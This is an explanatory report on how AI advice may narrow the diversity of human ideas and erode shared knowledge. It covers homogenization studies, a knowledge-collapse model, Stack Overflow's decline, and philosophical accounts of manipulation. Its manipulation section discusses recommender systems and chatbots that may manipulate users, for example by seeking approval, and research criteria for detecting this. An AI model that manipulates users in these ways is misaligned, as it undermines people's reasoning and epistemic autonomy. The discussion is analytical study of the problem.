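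Differences in people's backgrounds are one source of this variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors in English, and those whose first language was not English contributed more diversity than native speakers. When everyone received ideas from an AI, diversity fell in both groups and the difference between them was no longer detectable. When the AI only refined people's own ideas, both the diversity and the difference between the groups remained. Language models simulating the writers always produced less varied metaphors than real people did.

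### Whether another company's model gives different ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that different companies' models overlap a great deal, so a population that uses many models may keep less of its variety than it would if each model had its own habits. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a range of open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 might have come from one if each model had its own manner.

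Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study did not collect any human answers for comparison. It also treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20 to 32 per cent of answers with different ideas pass that mark because they respond to the same prompt. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. The study's main example was that metaphors about time form just two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant image and many rare ones, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

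Their own data still suggest that switching to another company's model would do little to avoid similar answers. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. If two people each drew one of these metaphors at random, both would get a river about 65 per cent of the time.

Dolan reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and that the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that this held even after Wenger and Kenett allowed for differences in how the responses were structured. Ballestero and colleagues had also found that models' answers were more alike than people's when they asked for a city or a colour.

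Models from different companies may be giving increasingly similar answers. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different providers released at around the same time. When the models listed unusual uses for common objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of real users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The researchers treated each list of uses as a single text, so part of the larger drop could be due to the lists becoming more alike in length or layout.

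This is compatible with the finding of Terwiesch and colleagues that newer models produce more diverse product ideas, because the two studies measured different things. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the spread of many ideas from one model, while Patel and colleagues took one answer from each model and compared companies. Each company's model could be producing a wider range of answers while the ranges of different companies' models become more alike. Using several systems still adds variety, as the pooled product ideas showed, but less than the number of brands suggests.

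### Private gains and a shared loss

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how diversity changes as more people adopt an AI assistant. Pick two works at random. If a share x of people use the assistant, both works come from users with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). The average difference between works is therefore

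D(x) = (1 − x)² Dₕₕ + 2x(1 − x) Dₕₐ + x² Dₐₐ,

where Dₕₕ is the average difference between two unassisted works, Dₐₐ between two assisted ones, and Dₕₐ between one of each. In the invented figures below, two unassisted works differ by 0.60 on average and two assisted ones by 0.40.

| Share of people using the assistant | Diversity if assisted and unassisted works differ by 0.55 | Diversity if they differ by 0.70 |
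|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the right-hand column, diversity rises at first because the assistant adds a new kind of work to the pool. A trial with few users would therefore make the assistant look beneficial, even though universal use would reduce diversity by a third. Nguyen and colleagues found that several diversity curves peaked at partial adoption when the AI drew on five models and many personas. Diversity fell steeply when people copied a single model's output. They created these curves by mixing works from separate groups, so they did not observe a real population adopting AI.

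The formula also shows why individual writers have little reason to avoid the assistant. With a million writers and the figures in the middle column, the first to adopt it lowers collective diversity by about one ten-millionth. Once everyone uses it, a writer who gives it up restores only three ten-millionths but loses all of their own gain. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, that gain was better work, often with less effort. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example.

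Unlike the drivers in Braess's example, the writers may not suffer themselves. Much of the loss falls on readers, who find fewer kinds of story, and on anyone searching for an unusual idea. No single rating reveals this loss. Each reader in Doshi and Hauser's experiment judged six stories, two on each topic, which is too few to notice that hundreds of others resembled them. A company that improves its chatbot by asking users to rate one answer at a time can't detect the similarity from those ratings either. No writer, reader or company has to intend the narrowing, because each responds to the quality of single works and the loss exists only in the collection.

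### What preserves variety

Whether AI assistance makes ideas more alike depends heavily on how people divide the work with it. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas, most of them with help from a language model. A model that rewrote the ideas improved their quality substantially but made them less diverse. A model that only asked questions improved quality too, and increased diversity. Its users kept building on their own ideas and felt more ownership of the results. A second experiment, with 640 people devising products, supported these findings.

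It is less clear at which stage people should contribute. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into steps, from planning to final revision, and had people do one step while AI did the rest. When people did the planning, the stories were more diverse than those written entirely by AI, and readers found them just as creative. When people did the revising, the stories were also more diverse, but somewhat less creative. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found more diversity when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the text than when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote. People working from AI ideas produced more diverse scientific hypotheses than people working alone, but slightly less diverse stories.

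These results are compatible, since a human plan can improve on writing done entirely by AI and still produce less variety than human writing. They are harder to reconcile with the metaphor experiment, where AI ideas reduced diversity and AI refinement did not. Perhaps a metaphor is little more than its central idea, so someone who borrows one has almost nothing left to add, whereas a story or hypothesis leaves more to the writer. The AI's ideas can also vary. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas and found that this variety can preserve the diversity of people's stories.

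Rewards can change how alike people's writing becomes, even when the software stays the same. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could use a chatbot freely. Some participants competed for originality bonuses, while others earned bonuses for technical quality. Most chatbot users asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were strikingly similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted the drafts unchanged, and their edits restored much of the lost diversity.

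Among the people who used AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference was not statistically significant. They kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text, with a modest loss of technical quality, and their work was still less diverse than that of people writing alone. An employer, teacher or publisher who rewards originality can therefore give each writer the private reason to differ that the formula leaves out, provided someone compares the works with one another. Practice with AI does not replace this incentive, because the participants with the most experience of these tools relied more heavily on their suggestions and produced more similar work.

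## How good AI advice could erode shared knowledge

Writers who borrow a chatbot's ideas can make their collective writing less varied. People who take an AI system's advice about their own problems may also stop adding to shared knowledge. A programmer who works out why a program crashes can fix it, and also learns something about the programming language that could help others. If an AI agent supplies the fix, the programmer can repair the program without anyone learning this about the language.

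*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this concern mathematically and proves that accurate advice can cause "knowledge collapse", in which a community's general knowledge shrinks to nothing. Nobody has to intend this, and the people in the model reason correctly, unlike the battery testers who counted the same evidence twice.

### Learning as a by-product

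In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as what a bond is or how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Personal knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or how much risk an investor can bear. Personal knowledge has no value without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who records every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

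When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge about their own situation and add to general knowledge. Each person adds too little to general knowledge to affect their own decisions, so they consider only what they will learn about their own situation. They therefore produce general knowledge only as a by-product, and less of it than would be best for everyone. General knowledge increases the reward for effort by making personal knowledge more useful, but AI advice about personal matters reduces that reward.

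The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's error. Let x be the precision of general knowledge and y the precision of a person's knowledge about their own situation. In a simple version, a decision succeeds if both estimates are within one unit of the truth, which happens with probability G(x) × G(y). Here G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With units chosen to keep the formulas short,

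y = s + e + a,

where s is what the person knows at the start, e is their effort and a is the precision of the AI's advice. Effort costs e^α/α, and people increase it until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

e^(α − 1) = G(x) × g(y),

where g is the slope of G. The slope gets flatter as y rises, so better advice means less effort. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. If N people share what they learn and d measures how much the world changes in each period, the next period's general knowledge follows from

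1/x_next = 1/(x + Ne) + d.

### Two stable states

If general knowledge reaches zero, it stays there, because effort then has no reward. Whether a small stock shrinks towards zero depends on ε = 1/(α − 1), the percentage by which effort rises when its reward rises by 1 per cent. When the stock x is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to x², while the effort people make is proportional to x^(ε/2). Suppose ε is 5 and the stock falls to a tenth of its level. Maintaining it takes a hundredth as much effort as before, but people make only about a three-hundredth as much, so the stock keeps shrinking. If ε is below 4, the effort people make falls more slowly than the effort needed, and any stock above zero recovers.

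When ε is above 4, there can be two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, separated by a tipping point. Better advice reduces effort at every level of knowledge, which lowers the upper stable state and raises the tipping point. A community then needs more general knowledge to avoid sliding to zero. If the advice is accurate enough, the upper state and the tipping point meet and disappear, and every community ends up with no general knowledge.

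The table applies these equations to invented figures, with 10,000 people, ε = 5, s = 1 and d = 0.1. The community has settled at its upper state before the AI arrives.

| Precision of AI advice | Tipping point | Upper stable state | Good decisions at first | Good decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 5.7 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 77% | 59% |
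| 0.6 | None | None | 78% | 0% |

The adviser that eventually leads to collapse looks like the best one at first. For the first five periods, people decide better with it than they did without AI, but from the sixth they decide worse. Each period represents a new cohort of decision-makers, so an ordinary trial would end long before the harm appeared.

The collapse also depends on how many people take the advice. One person who stops learning reduces the community's effort by a ten-thousandth. If several companies share the customers, each can truthfully report that its advice improves its users' decisions. A small company that made its advice worse would lose customers and do almost nothing to save the stock of shared knowledge. Similarly, an app maker in Braess's example could not shorten its drivers' trips by acting alone.

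### Limiting accuracy on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know at the start, a single level of AI accuracy is best for long-run welfare. In the invented example, that level is a precision of about 0.2, and collapse becomes unavoidable at about 0.56. When ε is below 4, there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still declines as advice improves, and welfare approaches zero if accuracy keeps rising.

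Larger communities can withstand only slightly more precise AI advice. The limit on precision grows with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so a very large community would have to square its size to withstand advice twice as precise.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that adds random noise to AI advice. If the advice has precision a and the noise has precision k, users receive advice with precision 1/(1/a + 1/k). Noise with precision 0.3 would lower the precision of the table's 0.6 adviser to 0.2. The best policy is to withhold all AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then allow advice up to the best level of precision. A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the first step.

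This result is a weak basis for regulation. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the losses of people who go without good advice in the first phase don't affect the average, however long that phase lasts. A regulator would also need to know ε, which they do not estimate. A value above 4 means people respond very strongly to incentives, and compulsory training in fields such as medicine makes such a response less likely.

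Another remedy, with fewer drawbacks, is to help people share what they learn more effectively. In the model, this always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to do this.

### One general adviser or several local ones

The AI in this model gives only personal advice. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues instead study an AI that gathers general knowledge by averaging people's beliefs. In each round, it keeps a share ρ of its previous answer and takes the rest from the current average:

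new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

People's first beliefs rest on independent evidence, but their later beliefs increasingly repeat one another's. An AI that updates quickly keeps learning from these later beliefs, so it preserves less of the early evidence than one that updates slowly.

In the earlier example of two separated groups, the majority's evidence gets 76 per cent of the weight in the final consensus without AI, although its fair share is 67 per cent. Suppose an AI's training data represent both groups in proportion to their size, but only the minority uses the AI, giving it 90 per cent of the weight when forming beliefs. By the paper's formula, an AI that keeps 99 per cent of its old answer in each round lowers the majority's share to 68 per cent. An AI that keeps only 1 per cent raises it to 83 per cent, which is worse than having no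 AI.

If both groups used the fast AI and gave it half the weight, the majority's share would be 70 per cent, which is better than 76. The same design can therefore help or harm depending on who uses it, which its developers may not know in advance. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve beliefs across a range of conditions, and why no such weights exist when the AI updates too fast. Giving the minority extra weight can also help or harm. When people rely on the AI only a little, it helps if the groups are moderately separated, but can do harm if they are more mixed or more divided.

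The theorem that one global adviser does worse than specialised local ones on at least one topic assumes that the global adviser gives each group's views the same weight on every topic. If people on the coast know about fishing and people inland know about farming, such an adviser can't favour each group on the subject it knows best. But a large language model might learn to give more weight to different people on different subjects.

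### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Some evidence supports the first step in the knowledge-collapse model, in which people who get private answers contribute less in public. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for anyone to read. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), using the site's public database, reports that users posted 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, which was 99.3 per cent below the peak in March 2014. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) later reported 969 for September. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to the surveys in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

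AI is probably not the only cause of the decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, notes that it began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that a moderators' strike and new rules on AI content also disrupted the site in 2023. Newcomers had other reasons to leave, too. PPC Land cites research in which 49 per cent of sampled posts by new users met obstacles such as closure or no reply.

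The number of questions is also a poor measure of knowledge. Some of the missing questions may have been repeats, and about 24 million old ones remain available. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a Stack Overflow executive's reply to predictions of the site's demise, which was that the knowledge still exists and people just reach it in a different way. But the archive becomes outdated as programming tools change, and almost nobody is now adding questions about new tools. Programmers may be sharing their knowledge elsewhere, which these counts would not show.

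The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that human visits fell 8 per cent in a year, although total visits rose because automated programs read more pages. None of these figures measures the model's later steps, in which general knowledge declines and decisions get worse.

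### The range of claims in chatbots and web search

Researchers led from the University of Copenhagen measured the variety of information that chatbots offer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 forms of request for each. They divided 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

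D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D can be read as an effective number of different claims. If two claims are equally common, D is 2. If one of them makes up 90 per cent of the total, D is only about 1.4.

GPT-5, the most diverse model tested, had an average diversity (D) of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the method tends to understate the diversity of the web pages.

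However, models' claims became more diverse over time in three of the four model families, which included models released between late 2022 and 2025. Claims were also more diverse when models could consult web pages before answering. Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. The models' knowledge leaned towards English sources. On topics tied to a particular country, their claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language version in five of the eight countries compared, and no country showed a statistically significant difference in the other direction.

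These results concern the information available to many users together, but a person who reads only the first search result may see less variety than a chatbot offers. D also counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score is not always better. The trend matters more than the gap for the risk of collapse, and so far it has been mostly towards greater variety. Wright and colleagues warn that this could change if AI-written text comes to dominate the web pages that models draw on.

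### Experts who keep knowledge alive

Everyone in the knowledge-collapse model is identical, makes decisions for one period, and learns only to improve their own decisions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who use decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers can play a similar role. AI advice does not remove their reason to share knowledge, because they are not doing it to solve their own problems.

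The objection is right that a few experts can prevent total collapse, but decisions may still succeed less often than they did without AI. Suppose that in the example with AI precision of 0.6, a group of experts adds 0.1 to the precision of general knowledge in every period, about 1.3 per cent of what the whole community added before AI. That precision then settles at about 1.5 instead of zero, and 62 per cent of decisions succeed in the long run, compared with 67 per cent without AI.

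But AI may interrupt the training of novices who would otherwise become experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed. This supports Robbins's view of today's experts but raises doubts about who will replace them.

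Other evidence suggests that experts are leaving too. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Experts who enjoy helping others may lose interest when fewer people ask for help. Their effort would then depend on novices, which would weaken Robbins's objection.

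### Knowledge that nobody understands

AI can also produce general knowledge itself. AI systems now prove major theorems, and computers can check the proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to cover part of this possibility by having AI add a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period. Mathematically, this works like Robbins's experts. In this version, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces people's effort and leaves the community with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have.

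The extension holds AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves. If both improve together, general knowledge could grow even as people study less. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a related case, in which better AI also helps people share what they learn. General knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes ever more accurate, unless sharing improves fast enough. With ε at 5, AI would have to multiply the reach of shared knowledge by about twelve for each extra unit of precision in its advice to prevent this.

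In all these versions, x stands both for the knowledge that exists and for the knowledge people can use. A computer-checked proof can be correct and public even if nobody understands why it works. An engineer can safely use an algorithm without following the proof behind it. But someone has to understand a result to explain it, judge whether it applies to a new case or see which question to ask next. AI may be able to do these things too, in which case knowledge could keep growing while people's understanding declined.

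The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying to protect researchers' understanding of the problems they solve. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The public list for STOC 2027 contains 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

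STOC's rules for 2027 limit each author to five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. AI can help prepare the slides but can't give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its authors can't explain it.

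In terms of the knowledge-collapse model, the video gives researchers a private reason to acquire general knowledge. The organisers call the rules experiments, and it is too early to know whether they work. An author could learn to repeat an AI's explanation without being able to answer a new question about it. The conference also won't publish the videos, so other researchers will benefit only if the authors use their papers and talks to pass on what they have understood.

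## Epistemic autonomy, and whether it can be lost without a manipulator

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, check and revise beliefs using their own reasoning and choice of sources. Philosophers commonly hold that manipulation undermines autonomy, but it is less clear whether people can lose epistemic autonomy without a manipulator. STOC asks researchers to explain their proofs because a person can have a correct result without understanding it. People who accept a chatbot's correct answer may likewise be unable to defend it or to tell if it were wrong.

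### Relying on others without losing autonomy

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes an extreme version of the ideal, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Matheson and Lougheed explain the problem with this version in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on epistemic autonomy. Life is too short to verify everything, and John Hardwig argued that anyone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Fricker also rejects this ideal for human beings. Epistemic autonomy worth having must therefore allow people to rely on what others tell them.

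Epistemic autonomy also differs from being right. A judge may keep prejudicial evidence from jurors to make a correct verdict more likely, but the jurors then can't weigh all the evidence for themselves. It differs from freedom of action too. A prisoner with a good library may have much epistemic autonomy, while a shopper who can buy anything may have little if every product review comes from one company.

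Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, would replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence". He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", then explain that it often requires listening respectfully. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as misleading a name for a skill that consists mainly of thinking with others and deferring to them. The name also lends support to people who reject experts and tell everyone to "do your own research".

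Changing the name doesn't settle which kinds of dependence are healthy. Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, holds that autonomous people may rely on someone else's judgement if they can give independent reasons for trusting it and will weigh it against contrary evidence. A patient without a medical degree can do this by consulting a second doctor who trained elsewhere, noticing whether the treatment works, and changing her mind if it doesn't. Dependence is compatible with autonomy to the extent that people can choose among independent sources, check what they hear and revise what they believe.

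The standard may also vary by subject. Few people object to taking an archaeologist's word for the age of a pot, but some philosophers think it wrong to adopt a moral belief just because someone else holds it.

### A town where every adviser is accurate

Suppose the residents of a town take their questions to ten AI advisers from ten companies. Each adviser answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, more than the residents could on their own. But every company chose the same model, so all ten advisers always give the same answer.

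If the advisers made mistakes independently, a second adviser would contradict 19 out of 20 of the first one's mistakes, and the disagreement would warn the resident to look further. In this town, the advisers never disagree. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely to be correct, two independent advisers who agreed would be wrong only about once in 360 answers. Here, two advisers who agree, or even all ten, are still wrong once in 20 answers, so a resident who takes their agreement as confirmation will be far too confident.

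The residents probably get more accurate answers now, but they have lost any real choice of sources. They can still check a frost forecast by looking at the garden in the morning, but they have no such test for many other answers.

Beliefs accepted from an adviser are also harder to revise. Levy recounts Jonathan Matheson's argument that people who have worked through a question themselves can better handle evidence against their conclusion. Someone who has only accepted an adviser's answer can't know whether the adviser took that evidence into account. A resident could ask, but the reply would come from the same model that gave the answer.

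A town that relied on one excellent encyclopedia would have much the same problem, even without AI. Agreement itself is not the problem. When scientists reach the same result through separate tests, their agreement is strong evidence because each test could have turned out differently.

The residents would regain some autonomy if they learned that all ten advisers use the same model, even if the advisers' answers didn't change. They could stop counting the advisers as ten opinions and judge the model by its record on questions they can check.

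### Two people with the same belief

Ada and Ben both come to believe that a food supplement prevents memory loss. Over a month they see the same articles in the same order and get the same answers from a chatbot. Neither hears about the trials that found no benefit. The supplement's seller planned all of this for Ada, but nobody planned it for Ben. A recommender promoted hopeful articles because people clicked on them, websites used AI to write more of whatever attracted clicks, and the chatbot learned from those websites.

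Ada and Ben have the same evidence, the same gap in it and, so far, the same chance of noticing the gap. If epistemic autonomy is an ability, they have lost the same amount of it. But Ada, unlike Ben, also has a complaint against someone. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026), gives a comparable example in which a man on a crowded train deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, making him late for the interview. The rival would also have been late if the crowd had jostled him out by accident, but only the deliberate bump wrongs him.

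Some philosophers include this difference in their definition of autonomy. For Joseph Raz, autonomy rules out subjecting one's will to another person's, and C. A. J. Coady's account of intellectual autonomy includes freedom from domination. By these standards, Ada has lost something that Ben still has, because the seller controls what she reads. An unplanned joint effect can't put people under a manipulator's control, though it can still reduce their ability to think for themselves.

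Their situations may also differ later. If Ada starts reading medical journals, the seller may look for a way to reach her there, while nobody will pursue Ben if he does the same. But if Ada discovers the scheme, she has a reason to doubt everything she read that month. Ben has no scheme to discover, and every writer he read may have been sincere.

Sarah Buss doubts that even Ada has lost autonomy, because people who are manipulated still make their own choices. One reply, suggested in the encyclopedia, is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is plausibly a loss of one kind of autonomy. If Ada wants to protect her memory and buys something useless, she has suffered that loss. Ben has suffered it too, so the reply also supports the view that autonomy can be lost without a manipulator.

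### Whether manipulation requires intent

The argument that nobody manipulated Ben has two premises: manipulation requires some kind of intention, and neither the systems nor their makers had it. The formal tests of intent bear on the second premise, but philosophers also disagree about the first.

In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, for example by making a belief false or an emotion inappropriate. The seller attempted this with Ada, but nobody attempted it with Ben. Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get people to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Manne argues that Joan can be manipulating them even without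 consciously intending to. On both accounts, manipulation still requires someone with an aim, though that person may be unaware of it, as Joan may be.

Klenk calls manipulation "careless influence" in *(Online) Manipulation*. A manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The influence need not be hidden. Klenk's example is Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies do it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is wrong, since parents often influence small children in this way.

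In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because a manipulator may plan carefully. He also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function. A video recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and it doesn't select videos in order to reveal reasons for watching them. Klenk therefore counts its influence as manipulative, whatever its designers intended. He acknowledges that the account may classify too many AI systems as manipulative.

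Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues give another account of manipulation without intent in "Manipulative Machines", which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises. In a hypothetical example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people. It learns to show extremist videos alongside gun advertisements, because even people who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, but the algorithm seems to have manipulated those viewers.

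Pepp and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, and they add that the tendency to influence people in this way must partly explain why the feature or behaviour is there. The algorithm meets this second condition, since it shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching. Without the condition, the definition would cover too much. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him, because Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

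The accounts differ on these cases and on an example discussed by Moti Gorin and Klenk, in which a politician uses rational arguments only because they win votes.

| Case | Noggle (1996) | Klenk's indifference account | "Manipulative Machines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller hides contrary evidence from Ada | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The politician uses sound arguments only to win votes | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
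| The algorithm learns to show extremist videos | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The stranger reminds Daniel of his former partner | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

The politician's case matters for chatbots. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may give good reasons only because users rate them highly. On Klenk's account this could be manipulation, even though users end up with good reasons. Pepp and colleagues' account avoids that result because sound arguments don't bypass reasoning. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intent can still call an algorithm's influence "manipulation-like", a term the encyclopedia takes from Sven Nyholm.

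Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They propose four things to examine:

- **Incentives:** whether changing people would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system acts as if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will serve its objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of what the system is trying to change in them.
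- **Harm:** whether a person would have been better off if the system had acted differently.

An incentive to manipulate people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and even an untrained system could, with very low probability, behave manipulatively by chance. The other criteria for manipulation are hard to measure. Asking people whether a system has secretly changed them may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers need to know how a person would have changed without the system. A news recommender that changes someone's beliefs may only be keeping them informed.

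### From one manipulative system to many

These accounts mostly concern a single manipulator, and extending them to many systems raises new problems. Under Klenk's account, the recommender that promoted hopeful articles to Ben may be manipulative on its own, because its function is to attract clicks. The websites' AI writers may be too. Ben would then have several manipulators, none of which intended him to form his belief, but the systems together would not necessarily be another manipulator.

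In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk proposes setting aside accidental influence. A single system's influence is not accidental if the system has the function of affecting people. The joint effect of many systems usually has no such function, because no person or process selects the combination for its effect on people.

The condition that Pepp and colleagues add excludes Daniel's stranger, but the account would need a further condition to cover joint effects. A feedback loop might seem to meet the existing one. Hopeful articles about the supplement multiplied partly because earlier ones had led people to click, so their influence helps to explain why there are so many. A queue outside a bank can also grow because the sight of it panics passers-by into joining. Its tendency to cause panic then partly explains why it is there,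 but it would be odd to say that the queue manipulates anyone, so the further condition would have to exclude it.

Carroll and colleagues' criteria can also miss a joint effect if investigators apply them to one system at a time. Suppose one company's recommender makes people's tastes more predictable, and only a second company profits. The first recommender has no incentive to cause the change, and the second company's recommender didn't cause it. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without one system may not reveal harm either. If one of the town's ten advisers disappeared, residents would be just as unlikely to catch a mistake.

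Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) is more promising because it separates manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. It defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, in the relevant sense, and argues that technology can enable such injustice. A person might then be manipulated by an arrangement of systems even if no part of it was a manipulator. But anyone who said this about Ben would have to identify the injustice, and a shortage of good articles may not be one.

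The town is a clearer example of loss without a manipulator. Suppose the advisers give people the best reasons for each answer, as the companies designed them to. None of them is manipulative under any of these accounts, but the residents have still lost the protection of a second opinion.

### Experiments on AI prediction

AI may also change how people reason even when it gives them no advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and choice. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

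The researchers falsely told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. They said Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants did not know the supposed prediction, but they knew their choice could no longer change what was in the box, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

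In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the supposed AI, while 15.3 per cent did so with a random process. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

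How much money people lost by taking only Box B depended on the AI's prediction. If the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, they got $3 instead of $4. If it always predicted that they would take both boxes, they got nothing instead of $1. Averaged over everyone in the AI groups, the loss was between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of what people would have earned by always taking both boxes.

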